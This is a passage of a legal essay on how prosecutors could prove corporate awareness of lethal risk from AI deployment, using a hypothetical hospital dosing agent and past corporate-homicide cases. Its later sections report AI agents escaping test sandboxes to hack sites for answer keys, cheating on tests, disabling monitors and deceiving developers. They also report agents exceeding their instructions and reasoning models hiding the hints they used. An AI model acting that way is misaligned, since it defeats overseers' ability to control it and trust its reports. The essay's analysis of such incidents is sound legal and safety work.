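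Germany can fine a company up to €10 million for a manager's intentional offence and up to €5 million for a negligent one, and can also take away whatever the company gained from the offence. Volkswagen paid €1 billion over its diesel emissions in 2018, of which only €5 million was punishment and the rest was its gains. For the hospital company, the gains taken away could include the money it saved on pharmacists.

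### PG&E's 84 guilty pleas

On 8 November 2018 a worn hook broke on a transmission line owned by the Californian utility PG&E. The line started the Camp Fire, which destroyed most of Paradise and killed more than 80 people. In June 2020 PG&E pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter and one of unlawfully starting a fire. Its chief executive, Bill Johnson, entered the pleas, although he had joined the company after the fire.

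The judge fined PG&E the maximum of about $3.5 million, or roughly $42,000 per death. The total fine was only slightly more than the hospital company would pay for one year of pharmacists. PG&E had agreed to pay fire victims $13.5 billion in its bankruptcy, so civil claims cost it far more than the conviction did.

Nobody went to prison, because prosecutors charged no individuals. The line was about a century old, and many managers had made decisions about inspecting it over the years, so it was hard to blame one of them for the broken hook. Because PG&E pleaded guilty, no court had to decide whose negligence counted as the company's. The case is good evidence that a large company can be convicted of homicide even when no executive is, but it is a poor guide to how a contested trial would go.

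### Executives, engineers and board members

Prosecutors can use collective knowledge only against the company. If the tester's report never reached the engineer, a court can't treat the engineer as having read it.

An executive who received a warning is usually the easiest person to charge, as in the Film Recovery case. English courts have imprisoned managers of small companies in such cases. Two workers at Greenfeeds drowned in a tanker of pig feed after the company "simply ignored" repeated warnings. Kingsley Napley reports that in 2022 the company was fined £2 million, a senior manager was jailed for 13 years for gross negligence manslaughter, and a director was jailed for 20 months. If prosecutors can't prove manslaughter, they can charge a director whose consent, connivance or neglect led to the company's breach of safety law.

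American food and drug law allows an executive to be convicted of a violation they knew nothing about. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a warehouse because he had the authority to prevent the problem. The same statute covers medical devices, which may well include software that sets doses without a clinician's check. The offence is normally a misdemeanour, and the chief executive would not be convicted of homicide.

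An engineer who objected but stayed has a good defence. Knowing about a danger is not in itself a crime. A prosecutor must also show that she contributed to the death or failed to do something her job required. A written request for a pharmacist is strong evidence that she did not disregard the risk. Her position would be much worse if she later signed a false safety approval, or had the power to switch the agent off and left it running through a series of overdoses.

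An employee who knows of wrongdoing or danger can face more legal risk for keeping quiet than for staying in the job. In 2009 Germany's Federal Court of Justice upheld the conviction of a lawyer who ran internal audit at Berlin's street-cleaning company. He had learned that the company was overcharging residents and did not tell the board, though the court thought his job obliged him to speak up. The hospital engineer did speak up, but she might have to do so again if the agent started killing patients.

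In 1990 the same German court ruled that managers who had jointly decided against a product recall could not escape liability by arguing that the others would have outvoted them. The product was a leather spray that had given users serious breathing problems, and the managers' decision, at a meeting in May 1981, was unanimous. The court held each of them responsible for later injuries. It treated those injuries as intentional, even though nobody had identified the harmful ingredient.

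That case concerned injuries, not deaths, but it is a close German analogy for a board that leaves an agent running after bad reports. A director who knew both the error rate and that the check was missing would be in a similar position. A director who knew neither could not have conditional intent, although a prosecutor might argue that it was negligent to approve a medical agent without asking how often it made mistakes.

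### Does aggregation invent a guilty mind?

Calling the hospital company reckless in the three-colleague version attributes to it a decision that nobody made. Each colleague might have stopped the launch if they had known what the others knew. Hindsight adds to the unfairness, because a company with thousands of engineers will have a record of almost every possible failure somewhere, and investigators who start from a death can usually find the relevant records. McNeill, in *Getting corporates in the dock*, makes a related complaint that the senior-manager test puts deterrence ahead of fairness.

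Defenders of collective knowledge reply that companies choose how to divide their work and profit from dividing it. The hospital company combined the three colleagues' efforts when it built and sold the agent, so it could also have combined what they knew about safety. If the law counted only what one person knew, a company would be safest from liability when its testers never spoke to the people who approved launches. Gervais and Nay add that criminal law already attributes intent to companies, which have no minds, because it uses intent to allocate responsibility.

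The reply is convincing about facts. A company could have arranged for someone to read its own test reports, so it is fair to treat it as knowing what they contained. The reply is much less convincing about attitudes, because a court can't combine the states of mind of three people who never considered a death into the acceptance that conditional intent requires. The British offence and Canada's negligence rule more accurately describe the company's wrong, which was letting people launch a dangerous agent without finding out what their colleagues knew. But if the chief executive had told testers to keep error rates out of launch meetings because he did not want to hear them, he himself would have been wilfully blind.

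Some of the missing information may have been recorded without any employee knowing it. Suppose monitoring software had recorded the error rate in a log that nobody opened. The instruction in *Bank of New England* covered what employees know, so a prosecutor could not simply count the log's contents as company knowledge. Under the 2007 Act the prosecutor would not need to, because a jury could treat running a safety monitor that nobody reads as a management failure in itself.

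## What deployment records can prove about awareness of risk

The strongest evidence against the hospital company's chief executive is the engineer's written request for a pharmacist. Executives seldom admit what they knew, so prosecutors usually have to infer it from deployment records, such as test results, incident logs, emails and the minutes of release meetings. The table lists what each kind of record can contribute.

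| Record | Was the hazard known? | How likely did it seem? | Who read it? | Why did they go ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-release tests | Yes, if the test produced the dangerous error | Gives a rate, but only for the test conditions | The testers, and anyone they sent the results to | Nothing |
| Published risk reports | Usually only in general terms | Seldom a figure for one particular use | The managers who approved the text | The official reasons |
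| Incident and near-miss logs | Yes, from the first entry | A rate in real use, if staff report most errors | The safety team, and managers if someone told them | The response to each incident may suggest it |
| Agent logs | Only once a person has looked | Experts can calculate it afterwards | Often nobody | Nothing |
| Staff warnings | Yes, often in detail | The writer's opinion | The recipient, if he opened it | His reply may reveal it |
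| Release decisions | Yes, if the risk was on the agenda | Sometimes | Everyone who attended or signed | Often the best evidence |
| Refused safeguards | Yes, for the danger the safeguard addressed | Rarely, without other records | The person who refused | Cost or delay, if anyone wrote down the reason |

The date of a record can be as important as its contents. An overdose that staff logged in March can help prove what the chief executive knew in April, but not what he knew at the launch in January. An error-free test is decent evidence that the person who read the results expected no deaths, even though, as the earlier calculation showed, it does not rule out a surprisingly high error rate.

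A published risk report is often weaker evidence of awareness than it appears. Lawyers may have added a warning that the agent "may make mistakes" without anyone having measured the risk. The report is more useful to a prosecutor if it contradicts an internal document. If the hospital company had told its customers that fatal errors were impossible while its own estimate was two deaths a year, someone might have known of the risk and hidden the figure, or the report's writer might never have seen the estimate.

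A jury may acquit a defendant despite staff messages that seem incriminating. In 2016 Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 MAX, told a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)" about a flight-control system that later contributed to two fatal crashes. Prosecutors charged him with fraud. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had kept him uninformed, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

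### Awareness, acceptance and proof

If the chief executive had told the engineer that the company could live with two deaths a year, he would have shown that he knew of the risk and accepted it. A bare "no" proves that he read the request but shows very little about his attitude to a death. The court would have to infer his attitude from other facts, such as the indicators the Italian judges listed in the ThyssenKrupp case.

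The bare "no" is therefore worth more to a prosecutor in New York, where recklessness does not require acceptance, than to one in Berlin.

The prosecution must also prove its case beyond reasonable doubt, and small doubts about separate facts add up. Suppose there was no reply, and jurors were 90% sure of each of four facts: that the email arrived, that he opened it, that he believed the estimate, and that he knew nobody else was checking the doses. If the facts were independent, the jurors would be only about 66% sure of all four. Judges do not ask juries to multiply probabilities, and in practice the facts are connected, because a single reply could prove both of the first two. But the calculation shows why a one-line reply from the chief executive can be stronger evidence than many reports with no sign that he read them.

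### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan and knocked out the power that cooled its reactors, and explosions followed. Three former executives of the operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), were tried for professional negligence over injuries at the plant and the deaths of 44 people, almost all of whom died because of the evacuation. According to CNIC's *News Watch*, a bulletin from a Japanese nuclear-information group, public prosecutors had declined to charge anyone, but a review committee twice voted to prosecute, and court-appointed lawyers conducted the case.

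In spring 2008, a company working for TEPCO calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.707 metres at the Fukushima Daiichi plant. The reactor buildings stood on ground only 10 metres above the same reference level. One of the defendants, Sakae Muto, knew the result. That July he decided to ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to examine the assumptions behind it instead of ordering protective works, and in August he told his superior, Ichiro Takekuro. The prosecution therefore had little trouble showing who had received the warning.

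The Supreme Court of Japan (2025) nevertheless upheld the acquittals of the two surviving defendants. The court focused on how credible the number was. It came from a 2002 assessment by a government earthquake body, which thought that a large tsunami-causing earthquake could strike anywhere along a long stretch of the Japan Trench, with about a 20% chance in 30 years. The body later rated its confidence in this part of the assessment as low, and other authorities had not fully adopted it in their planning. The judges held that the information was not enough to make the executives aware of a "realistic possibility" of a tsunami above 10 metres.

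The 20% figure also sounds more urgent than it was. If the danger was constant over time, the figure implies about a 2% chance of an earthquake anywhere in the zone during the 35 months between the estimate and the disaster.

The court-appointed lawyers prosecuting the case also failed to prove that TEPCO could have finished a sea wall in time, so the only measure that would have prevented the accident was shutting the plant down. The lower court had reasoned that a company with a legal duty to supply electricity needs a strong warning before it must take such a drastic step, and the Supreme Court accepted its conclusion. This reasoning would help an AI deployer such as the hospital company less, because it could have hired pharmacists or switched the agent off in one ward.

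An estimate can fail to prove that an executive was aware of a risk even if he read it, because he may have had good reason not to believe it. The hospital company's chief executive could make the same argument as Muto if the company's figure came from a disputed model of how agents fail, but hardly if it came from overdoses that the company's own testers had watched the agent order. The charge at Fukushima was only negligence, so the same evidence would have been even less likely to prove conditional intent.

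Other judges drew the opposite conclusion from the same estimate. In 2022 the Tokyo District Court, hearing a civil claim by shareholders, found that the 2002 assessment had "a considerable scientific reliability" and called Muto's delay "unforgivable" (The Asahi Shimbun, *'Angry' court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs' inaction*, 2022). It ordered four former executives to pay the company more than 13 trillion yen, but the Tokyo High Court reversed that decision in June 2025. The judges differed about the science, so the lower civil standard of proof can't fully explain the disagreement.

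In a separate opinion, Justice Koichi Kusano agreed with the acquittals but thought the prosecution might have based its case on the wrong failure. He thought TEPCO had a duty to report the 2008 estimate promptly to the government, which could have ordered protective measures. Each reactor had to stop for inspection at least every 13 months, and Kusano thought it could not have restarted until TEPCO had completed those measures, so the plant might have been shut down when the tsunami came. TEPCO did not report the estimate until 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami. Kusano admitted that it was uncertain whether the government would have acted in time. But a charge of failing to report the estimate would have avoided much of the dispute over how likely the tsunami was, because a company can have a duty to pass on a warning even if it doubts the warning.

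### Air France 447

Air France flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice crystals had blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes that measure a plane's airspeed, and the crew lost control after the readings failed. Air France crews had reported repeated icing incidents of this kind in 2008 and 2009.

In 2023, a Paris court acquitted Airbus and Air France of involuntary homicide over the 2009 Rio-Paris crash. It found some imprudence but "no indisputable link of causality" with the crash, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). The Cour d'appel de Paris (2026) convicted both companies on 21 May 2026 and fined each the maximum of €225,000, less than €1,000 per death. Both companies announced appeals to the Cour de cassation. Airbus (2026) objected that the ruling contradicted the public prosecutor's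 submissions and the investigating judges' 2019 decision to drop the case.

The Cour d'appel de Paris's *Les fautes retenues* (2026), the court's list of the faults it found, relies heavily on how Air France and Airbus handled earlier incidents. Air France had dealt badly with its crews' safety reports and had not trained pilots for probe failure. Airbus had been slow to inform airlines and had kept the failure classified as "major", when classifying it as "dangerous" would have allowed the authorities to ground the aircraft. The judges thought that Airbus should have added a cockpit message explaining the cause of the failure as soon as the first incidents affecting all three probes occurred.

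The "major" rating shows how one record can help either side, depending on the charge. The court classed every fault on its list as negligence, and for that charge the low rating was the mistake. If prosecutors had needed to prove that someone at Airbus knew people would probably die, the rating would have helped the defence, because it suggests that Airbus's staff did not think the failure was that dangerous.

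The case is therefore good evidence that a company can be convicted on the basis of an incident log it ignored, but the conviction did not require proof that anyone was aware of the risk. Individual managers would have been harder to convict because, under French law, a person who contributes only indirectly to a death must have committed a more serious fault than ordinary negligence, whereas ordinary negligence is enough to convict a company.

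An AI deployer that receives the same error report from several hospitals is in a similar position to Air France. The deployer cannot predict from near misses how many patients will die, but each near miss makes it harder to explain why nobody wrote to the other hospitals.

### *Benavides v. Tesla*

In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driving-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and looked for it. The car ran through a T-junction at about 60 miles per hour and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

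McGee admitted that he had not been watching the road, and he had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode the automatic speed control. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami held Tesla one-third responsible. The jury set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla owed about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages. In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial.

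The punitive award against Tesla is the closest an American jury has come to finding a maker of driving software reckless over a death. Florida allows punitive damages only for intentional misconduct or gross negligence, which its statute defines as conduct so reckless that it amounts to conscious disregard of, or indifference to, other people's lives or safety. The plaintiffs could point to earlier Autopilot crashes and to a 2017 recommendation from the National Transportation Safety Board that carmakers restrict such systems to the roads they were designed for. Tesla had continued to let drivers use Autopilot on other roads.

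But plaintiffs only have to prove gross negligence by "clear and convincing" evidence, a lower standard than in criminal cases. They also don't need to identify a particular executive who knew of the danger and disregarded it. The jury gave no reasons, so nobody can tell whether the safety recommendation or the way Tesla advertised Autopilot persuaded it.

The case also involved a dispute over a missing log. Shortly after the crash, the car sent video and sensor data to Tesla and deleted its own copy. Tesla said for years that it did not have the data. The plaintiffs' experts then recovered traces of the upload from the car's computer, and the file was found on Tesla's servers. Tesla denied hiding it on purpose. If the plaintiffs could not have paid for that analysis, the jury would have known less about what the car detected before the crash.

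### Agents that left their test environments

The most detailed public records of AI incidents concern hacking and cheating, not deaths. The best-known incident is the break-in at Hugging Face that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. Gold's *OpenAI subpoenaed by Alabama attorney general over Hugging Face hack* reports that OpenAI's agents were taking a test of hacking ability and went looking for the answers. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 separate actions in the attack. Anthropic has disclosed similar escapes.

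The Office of the Alabama Attorney General (2026) quickly subpoenaed documents about the intrusion as part of a consumer-protection investigation. Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records* reports that a group of Republican attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records and not to punish whistleblowers, and accused it of running the test without its normal safeguards. Casar (2026), the congressman behind the superintelligence bill, complained to Sam Altman that OpenAI had not released the agents' logs. He also thought the company's answers revealed "improper sandboxing", a failure to properly seal off the test environment.

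On 28 September 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, used incidents like these in a civil motion, separate from his criminal subpoenas. He asked a court in Highlands County to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails, and to bar minors in the state from using ChatGPT. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that the motion cites the Hugging Face attack, an attack on the coding service RubyGems, attempted hacks of US government websites and an agent's access to an Australian Medicare statistics portal. Uthmeier also argues in the motion that OpenAI's leaders have publicly endorsed the kind of restraint he is requesting.

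The motion also relies on a news report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) reports that most of the incidents investigated so far are not known to have caused real-world harm. OpenAI replied that it wanted to work with the states on industry-wide rules.

These records are strong evidence that OpenAI and Anthropic have known, at least since each discovery, that their agents sometimes ignore limits. *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (Sutton, 2026) reports that some of the incidents happened without OpenAI's knowledge. Those incidents can't prove what anyone at the company knew beforehand, but they are evidence that its monitoring was poor.

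Deployment records of an AI agent's misbehavior are much weaker evidence that a defendant knew someone might die than that the defendant knew the agent might misbehave. An agent that steals an answer key endangers data and property, not lives, and a general tendency to misbehave is an even vaguer warning of death than the explosion risk in the chewing-gum factory case.

Cheating rates have the same limitation. In early December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. It reported that across 25 scenarios OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, against 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. The highest rates were 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

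A prosecutor would need more numbers to turn such a rate into expected deaths. Suppose the hospital agent cheated on 4.1% of its 2 million orders, or 82,000 a year. If one cheat in 1,000 altered a dose, and one altered dose in 100 killed the patient, the agent would cause about 0.8 deaths a year. Nobody has measured either fraction. If both were ten times higher, the estimate would be 82 deaths a year, and if both were ten times lower, it would be about one death in 120 years. The 4.1% also comes from selected scenarios, and an agent may cheat far less on routine orders.

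The published rates could still matter in court. A hospital that picked a model with a 50% cheating rate when one with a rate below 1% was available would struggle to justify its choice, unless it had tested both on drug orders and found the first one safer. A misbehaviour report can also give a deployer notice of lethal risk once the deployer connects the report to its own setting. If an engineer had told the chief executive that this model sometimes disables monitors, and that a monitor was the only thing preventing a tenfold overdose, the chief executive would have known about a danger to life.

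### What companies have to report

Reporting laws could create the kind of record whose absence Justice Kusano regretted. The main AI laws apply mostly to developers of the most powerful models.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | What developers must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | In force, and the Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026 | Serious incidents, including deaths, serious damage to health or property, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Without undue delay; ten days for a death under the EU's voluntary code of practice |
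| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | "Critical safety incidents", such as a loss of control that causes death or injury | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Similar incidents | 72 hours |

The AI Act also sets duties for high-risk uses of AI, including automatic logging and the reporting of serious incidents, but the EU agreed in 2026 to postpone them until December 2027 for most uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A fatal dosing error in Europe would normally fall under the existing medical-device rules, which already require the manufacturer to report a death within ten days.

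These laws would give a prosecutor limited help, because most of the duties begin only after somebody has been hurt. Under SB 53, for example, an escape counts as a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. A developer may also have to report an agent that deceives it to get round monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Many of the escapes in Florida's motion might therefore not have been reportable.

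SB 53 does require large developers to publish a safety framework and to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The statute defines a catastrophe as an incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A dosing agent that kills two patients a year falls far below that threshold, and the statute would not cover the hospital company unless it had developed a frontier model.

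A report establishes the date by which a company knew of a problem. If the company told a regulator in March that an agent had given a fatal dose, an executive who approved the report could not claim in June to have been unaware of the death.

### Records that prosecutors cannot read

A company may try to keep a damaging report out of court by having its lawyers commission it. In the United States, legal privilege protects what employees tell the company's lawyers to get legal advice, but it doesn't protect the underlying facts. An engineer could not refuse to testify about a system's error rate just because she had emailed it to a lawyer. Privilege also does not apply if the client sought the advice to commit a crime.

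When a company claims that a report is privileged, courts look at why it was commissioned. After hackers stole customer data from the bank Capital One, the bank argued that a consultant's report on the theft was privileged because a law firm had directed the work. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank to hand the report over, since it would have commissioned much the same report for business reasons anyway. A company that routinely tests its agents before release would have the same difficulty claiming privilege for the results. German companies have even less protection. In 2018 the Federal Constitutional Court let prosecutors examine files they had seized from the law firm that ran Volkswagen's internal investigation into diesel emissions.

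Privilege is therefore unlikely to protect ordinary test results from disclosure. It is more likely to protect the discussion of whether to launch, particularly if a lawyer attended to advise on liability, and that discussion is often the best evidence of accepting the risk.

### Whether the logs are reliable

British courts convicted more than 900 sub-postmasters in cases connected with Horizon, a faulty accounting system that showed money missing from their branches. Judges generally presumed that the computer was working properly, and few defendants had the means to prove otherwise. An AI agent's log deserves at least as much suspicion as Horizon's records, because the agent may have had access to the system that stored the log.

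Some parts of a log are also more trustworthy than others. A separate hospital system can confirm that the agent ordered 50 milligrams at 3:12 a.m., but the agent's written explanation for the dose may not match how it chose the number. In the 2025 study *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Anthropic researchers gave models hints to the right answers. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet, now an old model, used a hint, it mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. Neither the record of the order nor the agent's explanation shows what the chief executive thought.

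Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, would make the log of exchanges between user and agent the main evidence in civil cases. In one example, a man asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos, and overnight it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. A complete log would show where the agent went beyond arranging meetings and whether it asked him first. Yao's proposed "Reasonable Agent" standard would require developers to build in forensic logging and checks that the agent stays within its instructions. These logs may matter more in California, where the statute AB 316 prevents a defendant from relying on an AI system's autonomy alone as a defence.

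*Operational Agency* goes further and treats a system's goals as evidence of the intent of the people behind it, its predictions as evidence of their foresight, and its safety design as evidence of their standard of care. The safety design is the most useful to a prosecutor, because people choose the safeguards. Using predictions as evidence of foresight is risky in a criminal trial. If the system calculated a 5% chance that a dose would kill and ordered it anyway, its calculation does not prove that any person foresaw the death. It would be evidence of foresight if the system had sent the figure in a message that a manager opened.

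Engineers can make a log hard to alter unnoticed by giving each entry a digital fingerprint, calculated from its contents and the previous entry's fingerprint. If someone changes a dose in entry 500, the fingerprints from that entry onwards no longer match. A dishonest company could recalculate all of them, so an outsider, such as a regulator or an insurer, should receive the latest fingerprint every day. This protects recorded entries but can't reveal events that the software never recorded.

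Companies also delete logs to save money. Under the postponed EU rules, providers and deployers of high-risk systems will have to keep logs for at least six months. If the hospital agent killed a patient a year after its first overdoses, the company could lawfully have deleted the logs of those overdoses, unless another law required it to keep them longer.

### Declining to test

An executive who suspects that a system is dangerous may avoid confirming it. The US Supreme Court described such wilful blindness in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case that drew on criminal law. A company copied a rival's deep fryer, then asked a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. The court held that a defendant is wilfully blind if he believes there is a high probability that a fact exists and deliberately acts to avoid learning of it.

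The hospital company would be doing something similar if it hired an outside auditor and withheld the list of overdoses, or if it cancelled a test on newborn doses because the first results were alarming. If it skipped the test because nobody suspected that newborns were different, that would instead be negligence, however serious. If it suspected a problem but couldn't afford the test, a court might find it reckless but not wilfully blind, because its motive was to save money, not to stay ignorant.

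In homicide cases, the doctrine allows a court to treat a defendant as knowing an existing fact, such as that the agent confuses two units of weight, but not as being practically certain that a patient will die. A prosecutor who charges reckless manslaughter may not need the doctrine, because an executive who strongly suspects that an agent gives newborns fatal doses is already aware of a serious risk. In Germany, where courts can find conditional intent in someone who is indifferent to a death, a refusal to look may be evidence of that indifference.

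### Whether prosecution teaches companies not to write things down

Supporters of the negligence view worry that a company would be legally safer if it never wrote down its hazards. If they are right, lawyers will tell testers to record less.

Companies have edited their records in response to legal risk before. In a 2008 presentation, General Motors advised employees to avoid words such as "defect" and "death trap" in their reports. This was during the company's long failure to fix ignition switches that could cut a car's power and disable its airbags, a fault later linked to 124 deaths. The presentation became public in 2014, when a federal regulator fined the company for reporting the fault too late. It is good evidence of the practice, but General Motors was probably worried mainly about lawsuits and recalls, so sparing companies from homicide charges would not remove the incentive to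 edit records.

A medication error in Tennessee supports the objection more directly. In 2017 RaDonda Vaught, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, gave a patient a paralysing drug instead of a sedative, and the patient died. Vaught reported the mistake at once. A jury convicted her of criminally negligent homicide in 2022. Prosecutors didn't charge the hospital, which had not reported the error to the authorities as it should have. Nursing organisations warned that other nurses would stop admitting mistakes. Kentucky responded to such fears in 2024 by protecting healthcare workers from prosecution for errors that fall short of gross negligence or deliberate wrongdoing.

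Supporters of prosecution reply that good records often help the defence. An executive who claims he seriously trusted the agent will need to produce the tests he relied on, and a company with no tests would look grossly careless. They add that no one can build a useful agent without measuring its mistakes. This second argument is less convincing for rare lethal errors, because a company has to measure common errors to sell its product but may have little commercial reason to look for one fatal dose in a million.

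Legislators can also make it riskier for companies to stay silent about dangers than to disclose them. In the United States, destroying or falsifying records to obstruct a federal investigation already carries up to 20 years in prison. A law requiring companies to test for lethal errors and keep the results would remove much of the advantage of not looking for such errors. Aviation combines such duties with protection for people who report. American pilots have been able to report their mistakes confidentially to NASA since the 1970s. The aviation regulator normally waives the penalty for an inadvertent violation if the pilot reports it within ten days, but this protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

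A similar rule for AI could protect the engineer who records a near miss while still allowing the prosecution of a chief executive who reads the report and does nothing. The objection is strongest against prosecutors who would treat a list of possible hazards as proof that a company accepted them all. It is much weaker when an executive has refused an affordable remedy for a specific danger, because his refusal is then the main evidence against him and the engineer's report only shows what he refused. If he asked her to report by telephone instead of in writing, she could still testify about the calls, and a jury might well infer from his request that he already knew what she would tell him.
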